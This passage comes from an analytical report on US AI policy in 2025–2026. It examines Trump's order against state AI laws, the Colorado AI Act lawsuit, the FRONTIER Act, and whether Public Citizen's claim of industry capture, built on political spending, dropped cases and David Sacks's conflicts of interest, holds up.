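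Finally, in section 8, Trump asks his advisers to draft a federal statute that would preempt state AI laws. This is the only part of the order that could lead to preemption on the scale he wanted, and Congress would have to pass the statute.

### Fifty sets of rules

Trump's reasons for the order are separate from the question of his powers. In section 1 he argues that "50 different regulatory regimes" make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states in effect regulate companies beyond their borders. He has also said that the patchwork of state laws lets China catch up. A small company would benefit from a single rulebook, and a state that regulates how developers build a model does affect customers elsewhere. But most of the patchwork did not exist yet, since only four states (California, Colorado, Texas and Utah) had passed AI rules that applied across the private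 sector, according to Bedayn. Weissman replied that there was "zero evidence" of state rules impeding innovation. Neither Trump nor Weissman gave figures for compliance costs.

The administration also points to exemptions under which the draft statute must not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions bind only the drafters of the statute, although Bedayn described them as limits on the order, so the task force can still sue over a child-safety law.

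Minnesota bans AI tools that "nudify" people, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and xAI sued to overturn the ban. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department sided with xAI in August 2026, while a federal judge was considering whether to block the law. The department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in someone else's case (*Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, Raw Story, 2026). The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. One of Public Citizen's model bills also addresses sexual deepfakes.

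### What happened in Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the only state law Trump named in the order. It covered AI used in decisions such as lending, hiring and student admissions, and required developers and users of these systems to make disclosures and guard against discrimination. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to invalidate the law, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April. This was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

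In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) alleged that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It said the act required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race or sex, yet exempted algorithms that discriminate to increase "diversity". The department did not argue preemption. Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that models "should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI", as quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

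The department did not argue that the order gave the federal government power over Colorado, which supports Weissman's view of the law. But "bluster" was the wrong word, because within five months of Trump signing the order, the federal government was in court challenging the one law he had singled out.

Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on an injunction, Jenner & Block reported. The court never issued that ruling. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

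Colorado had been struggling with its AI act long before the Justice Department stepped in, so the state's decision to replace the act 20 days later doesn't show that federal pressure was the cause. A news report carried by ArcaMax in April said the state had already delayed the rules until June, and that both the technology industry and groups seeking to regulate AI had criticised them. Legislators were preparing their third attempt at a rewrite and expected to have a bill within days. The Associated Press found a similar retreat in other states, after governors had blocked broad bills they considered too hard on the industry.

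These causes are enough to explain why Colorado rewrote the act. Federal pressure may still have affected how much the legislators cut, or helped the bill pass after earlier failures, but showing that would require evidence from the legislators themselves. The administration cannot claim a legal victory either, because no judge ruled on its argument. In July the FTC still used the old act as its example of a state law that might be preempted, although Colorado had already repealed it, as Sequeira noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

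Public Citizen's prediction that the order would be "challenged in court and defeated" had not come true by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast was then still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute. Missed deadlines had slowed the order more than judges had. States kept legislating, as the group had advised. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-privacy group, told the Associated Press that state lawmakers, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. In Illinois, a bill requiring developers of advanced models to hire independent auditors passed almost unanimously.

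### The framework of March 2026

On 20 March the White House published the legislative proposals that section 8 had called for. In Public Citizen's *Trump Releases ‘Disgraceful’ AI Framework to Serve Big Tech*, Weissman said the framework would be "dead on arrival in Congress". He also said it "aims to preempt all state laws and rules dealing with AI", and that the result would be "no U.S. regulation of AI at all" apart from rules on intimate deepfakes.

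Under the White House's framework, states could still enforce general laws to protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, according to *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (Kim and O'Brien, 2026). They could also decide where data centres go and how their own agencies buy AI. They could not regulate AI development, punish a developer for a third party's unlawful use of its product, or "unduly burden" people who use AI for something that would be legal without it.

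Weissman's claim also leaves out general federal law. A ban on discrimination in hiring applies whether a person or a program rejects the applicant. The attorneys general cited a company that paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal suit over an AI tool that screened out applicants above a certain age. Public Citizen had asked the government in October 2025 to keep enforcing six such laws.

He had a better case on rules written specifically for AI. The White House advised against creating a new AI regulator, and Kim and O'Brien note that the framework did not address catastrophic risks such as out-of-control AI agents. If Congress had enacted the framework unchanged, states would have lost the power to make developers test their models for such risks, and no federal agency would have gained it. It is less clear whether state laws on children's chatbots would be exempt. The exemption, as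 reported, protects "general laws", and a statute written only for chatbots, like Public Citizen's model bill, might not qualify.

The description of the framework as "dead on arrival" has held up so far. House Republican leaders endorsed the framework, but a bill would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The idea of preemption survived, though, in narrower bills that offered some federal regulation in return.

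### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI bill that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal proposal yet for the safety of the most advanced models, but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill as written would do more harm than good.

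The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party, is narrower. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit, and the very largest would have to give a licensed outside assessor ongoing access. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use.

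In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The bill's sponsors aimed this restriction at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors, and their rules for the businesses and people who use AI. Most of the laws Public Citizen has worked on, such as those on deepfakes, fall outside these three areas.

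On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand. Branch had asked the House for something similar the previous December. The proposal would give up much of the uniformity that Trump wanted. Someone would also have to decide which laws are more protective, which is hard when, for example, a state requires more frequent audits but fewer incident reports. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when a new Congress begins and Democrats take control of the House.

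## Does the evidence show that the AI industry captured the policy?

When the White House released the AI Action Plan, Weissman said in Public Citizen's statement, "This is an AI plan written by Big Tech." The group has since supported the charge with tallies of the industry's political spending, lists of officials who came from technology companies, and a count of federal cases the administration dropped. These need separate treatment because political spending and favorable policy can each occur without the other.

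### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that capture must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They say that anyone who alleges it should first define the public interest in terms that others could dispute. The critic should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry's deliberate actions were enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

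Carpenter and Moss compare a merely plausible claim of capture to a murder case in which the victim had argued with his son days earlier. The police should question the son, but no court should convict him on the argument alone. In the book's third chapter, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter writes that decades of research have found agency decisions that match what industries wanted, but few studies have shown that capture was the cause.

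The two scholars accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. An industry may make a policy worse and still leave the public better off than with no policy at all. Public Citizen therefore does not have to show that companies dictated the whole plan.

### The $1.1 billion

In late 2025, while the White House was preparing the state-law order, *Robo-Trump* (Claypool, 2025) put "Big Tech" influence spending at $1,127.1 million. That total consisted of $764.5 million in political spending by executives and investors since the start of the 2024 election cycle, $314 million in lobbying by companies in the first nine months of 2025, and $48.6 million from companies and investors for Trump's inauguration and the ballroom replacing the East Wing. Some of this money had been pledged but not yet paid.

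The largest Republican donor, Elon Musk, gave $351 million, or 46% of the political spending, while the rest of the industry was divided. Claypool calculates that 74% of the total leaned Republican, but without Musk the share falls to about 52%. About a quarter of the money from other donors came from those who lean Democratic, such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and most of the rest came from donors whom Claypool classes as bipartisan or focused on a single issue. The second-largest sum, $116 million, came from Jeffrey and Janine Yass, who count as "Big Tech" because they invest in ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok.

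The lobbying total is even broader. It covers every issue on which electronics and internet companies lobbied, so it's impossible to tell how much of it concerned AI. The 20 biggest spenders include Samsung, Tencent, eBay and a video-game trade association, but not OpenAI. The Senate dropped the moratorium in the same nine months, so the industry lost its most important AI vote in Congress despite its lobbying.

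Of the $48.6 million, $21.6 million went to the inauguration. Google agreed to pay $22 million of the ballroom money to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over his suspension from YouTube. In Public Citizen's response to the March 2026 framework, Weissman later described such settlements as payments to end "bad faith lawsuits". If the suits were in bad faith, Trump was putting pressure on the companies. Google may still have hoped for something in return, but a payment made under pressure from a president is poor evidence that the company controls him.

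In Public Citizen's *$1.1 Billion in Big Tech Political Spending Fuels Attacks* (2025), Weissman said the industry was getting "a massive return on investment". Claypool's figures show how much the industry spent, but Claypool offers no evidence, such as early drafts, emails or testimony from officials, that the administration would have acted differently without the money. Public Citizen would need such evidence to show that the spending produced a return.

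Public Citizen has published two other totals, which differ mainly because they count different things. In August 2025, *Deleting Tech Enforcement* gave a total of $1.2 billion. That figure covers only technology companies facing federal investigations or enforcement, along with their executives and investors, but it includes cryptocurrency firms. It also includes $222 million in payments to Trump's businesses, nearly all of which is the $193.6 million that crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun spent on Trump's crypto ventures and the $28 million that Amazon reportedly agreed to pay for a documentary about Melania Trump. Claypool's later total leaves out these payments but counts the whole sector's lobbying.

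The third total, $653 million, comes from Public Citizen's 2026 release *Big Tech CEOs Cozy Up to Trump*. It counts only spending directed at Trump and congressional Republicans, so the fall from $1.2 billion does not mean that the industry spent less. At least $545 million went to super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums for elections, and Musk supplied $361 million of that. Adding the three totals together would count Musk's 2024 donations three times.

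### The cases the administration dropped

*Deleting Tech Enforcement* comes closer to showing what companies received. Public Citizen listed 142 federal investigations and enforcement actions that at least 104 technology companies faced when Trump took office. Six months later, agencies had withdrawn 38 of them and halted nine, a third of the total.

Few of the 47 cases involved AI. Public Citizen classifies 23 as cryptocurrency cases and 11 as financial technology cases, with one PayPal investigation apparently in both groups. Only three involved companies that it lists under AI, and all three came from one Labor Department inquiry into unpaid wages and the treatment of workers at Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, and two of its partners.

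Kratsios spent four years as a managing director at Scale AI before running the White House science office, and the company gave $125,000 to the inauguration. The Labor Department closed its inquiry into the company, but it did so shortly after it stopped enforcing a rule on misclassifying employees as contractors, a change that affected employers generally. Public Citizen presents no evidence that Kratsios intervened.

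Broad policies explain many of the other cases too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau froze all its investigations and lawsuits in February 2025, whether or not the company involved had donated. The Justice Department froze every case in its Civil Rights Division before it dropped a hiring-discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX. Musk did have a motive. In a 2024 text message reported by The New York Times, he complained of government "initiatives of significance to take me down" and promised to help defeat Biden. The message is evidence of intent, but it concerns Musk's own legal troubles, not AI policy.

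Public Citizen also wrote that technology companies had benefited "disproportionately", but it did not compare their rate of dropped cases, one in three, with the rate for other industries. Its count is also rough in places. Two mergers account for four of the 47 entries because it lists each merging company separately, and one of those mergers went ahead only after a settlement required the companies to sell some assets. The group cautions that an investigation does not prove wrongdoing and that another administration might not have brought a case either.

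The administration kept pursuing the most valuable cases against technology companies. Meta gave $1 million to the inauguration and agreed to pay Trump $25 million to settle another lawsuit. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also visited the White House several times to try to prevent the FTC's monopoly trial. Trump let the trial go ahead after two of his competition officials argued for it in the Oval Office. The Justice Department kept pressing Google to sell its Chrome browser, although it stopped asking the company to sell its AI business. That concession is more relevant to AI than almost anything in the list of 47. Still, Meta's failure to prevent its trial suggests that donations don't decide such cases.

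### David Sacks and the people who wrote the plan

CSET lists Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio as the AI Action Plan's authors. Dean Ball, then an adviser in Kratsios's office, did much of the work. Statecraft, an interview series on how government works, calls Ball the plan's "organizing author", and Ball told Lawfare that leading the drafting was a large part of his job. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Ball joined in mid-April 2025 and returned in August to a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. So Weissman's phrase is wrong if it means that companies wrote the plan. It is fairer as a description of the officials in charge, since Kratsios came from Scale AI and Sacks from the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI until June 2026, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another large technology investor.

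Sacks is the most serious case. He was a special government employee, a temporary adviser who may work up to 130 days a year and keep private business interests, subject to ethics rules. *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, describes the ethics waivers that allowed him to work on AI policy. He sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a government-ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that worked "like a presidential pardon in advance".

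The New York Times counted at least 449 such stakes, according to *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, Public Citizen's December 2025 call for him to resign. The newspaper also found that Sacks's government role had raised the profile of *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, and helped its business. The podcast had co-hosted the July summit where Trump signed the orders that accompanied the plan, according to a caption in the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025). Gilbert said the administration's AI policies looked like a giveaway to technology billionaires "because they've been written by one of them".

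Sacks answered on the podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflict in his firm's holdings. But selling some assets at a loss does not remove his interest in the others. Someone with stakes in hundreds of AI-linked companies stands to gain from almost any policy that raises the value of the sector. Michigan Public reports that Sacks helped shape the state-law order and had urged the idea several times before Trump accepted it.

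Public Citizen overstated its case when it wrote that Sacks's status exempted him from anti-corruption laws. The criminal conflict-of-interest law did apply to him, which is why he needed waivers. The group is right that the arrangement was bad. Sacks's conflict of interest gave him a reason to favour the industry, but it does not show that he would have given different advice without it.

There was also a dispute about Sacks's time in office. Senator Warren's office (2025) noted in a September letter that any day on which a special government employee does more than minimal work counts towards the 130. Sacks stepped down on 26 March 2026, six days after the White House published its legislative framework. Reuters reported that he told Bloomberg Television his time as a special government employee had ended. An official told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that he would now co-lead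 the president's science and technology council with Kratsios. Its members include Zuckerberg, Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The council can only advise, but it gives these executives regular access to the White House.

### What the companies asked for and what they got

Companies sent the White House their proposals for the plan in March 2025, so their requests can be compared with the results. Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* concluded that the administration seemed ready to give the major AI companies nearly everything they had asked for except copyright exemptions for training models, but this overstates how many of their requests were met.

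OpenAI (2025) put relief from state law first, proposing that companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government on testing would no longer have to follow state rules on the security of the most advanced models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said such companies should not "have to go through the state stuff", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). Google also asked for preemption of state rules on developing these models. The July plan gave neither company what it asked for. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress, and the plan's measures on state rules, such as the funding condition and the review by the Federal Communications Commission, did not preempt any state law by themselves. The administration's March 2026 framework came much closer to the request, as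 it would stop states from regulating AI development at all.

OpenAI and Google wanted the government to protect their ability to train models on other people's copyrighted work. OpenAI warned that without that ability "the race for AI is effectively over". The plan gave them no copyright exemption, although it was among the requests worth most to them.

The plan matched OpenAI's wishes more closely on data centres. OpenAI suggested exempting AI infrastructure from full environmental review, and the plan proposed that kind of exclusion. OpenAI also supported federal loan guarantees and advance purchase commitments, and Trump's data centre order authorised both. But OpenAI had listed these among "solutions already proposed by this Administration". The company was endorsing the government's ideas, so a critic who counted these matches as evidence of OpenAI's influence would get the direction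 of influence backwards.

The companies did not all want the same things. Just Security, a law and policy site, compared the submissions and listed Google and OpenAI among the explicit supporters of preemption, but not Anthropic. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and give it legal powers to test models for national-security risks. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the plan did adopt federal evaluations of those risks, along with new screening rules for laboratories that order synthetic DNA. Newspaper and magazine publishers asked for limits on "abusive dominance by Big Tech". Because the plan draws on several of these submissions, it cannot have come from any one of them.

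Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and law. This is the opposite of what one theory of capture predicts, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can supply. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are an unlikely route to this sort of capture. However, they did not measure whose requests agencies granted, and a company with an ally in the White House has less need to cite evidence in its comments.

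### Other explanations

The administration may simply believe in light regulation. *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, describes the plan as mostly a consolidation of orders Trump had issued since January 2025. Those orders came after the election spending, so the spending could still have influenced them. But donors also choose candidates who already agree with them. Before the inauguration, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos said of Trump that "he seems to have a lot of energy around reducing regulation" and offered to help. Public Citizen quotes this as an example of flattery, but the remark also suggests that Bezos was backing a policy Trump had already chosen.

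Competition with China is another possible motive, which both officials and companies cite. It is hardest to separate from commercial interest when both favor the same policy. The Times reported that Sacks sometimes recommended policies that went against national-security advice. If the report is correct, it suggests that rivalry with China was not always his first concern. Sacks rejects the newspaper's account.

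The plan also may not have harmed the public interest overall. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through the plan's proposals and judged them far better than the rhetoric around them. Public Citizen disagrees, but its case for capture depends on first showing that the plan did more harm than good.

The state-law order fits the charge of capture better than the plan does. Carpenter and Moss mention the repeated decisions of elected representatives as one possible standard for the public interest. By that standard, the order moved policy away from the public interest, since state legislatures had passed the laws and the Senate had refused a blanket moratorium on them. The industry's intent is also clear. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for the measure for months, according to Michigan Public, and an official with large AI investments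 pressed for it inside the White House.

Trump also signed the order despite opposition from his own side. Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, lobbied against Sacks's policies at Mar-a-Lago and asked, "Where's the risk mitigation?" Many Republicans in the states also objected. A president guided only by his party's usual respect for state powers would probably not have signed the order, so industry influence is a more plausible explanation for it than for the plan as a whole. But Trump may have found the companies' argument about start-ups and China convincing. Bannon told NPR that he had a bigger problem with Sacks's "judgment" than with his conflicts of interest.

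In autumn 2026 Trump began to speak more favourably of guardrails for AI. This is some evidence against any claim that the industry dictates what he says, but a president close to AI companies could also talk about guardrails, because some of those companies want federal rules that would replace state ones. If he signed a binding rule that his largest technology donors opposed, that would be much stronger evidence against capture.
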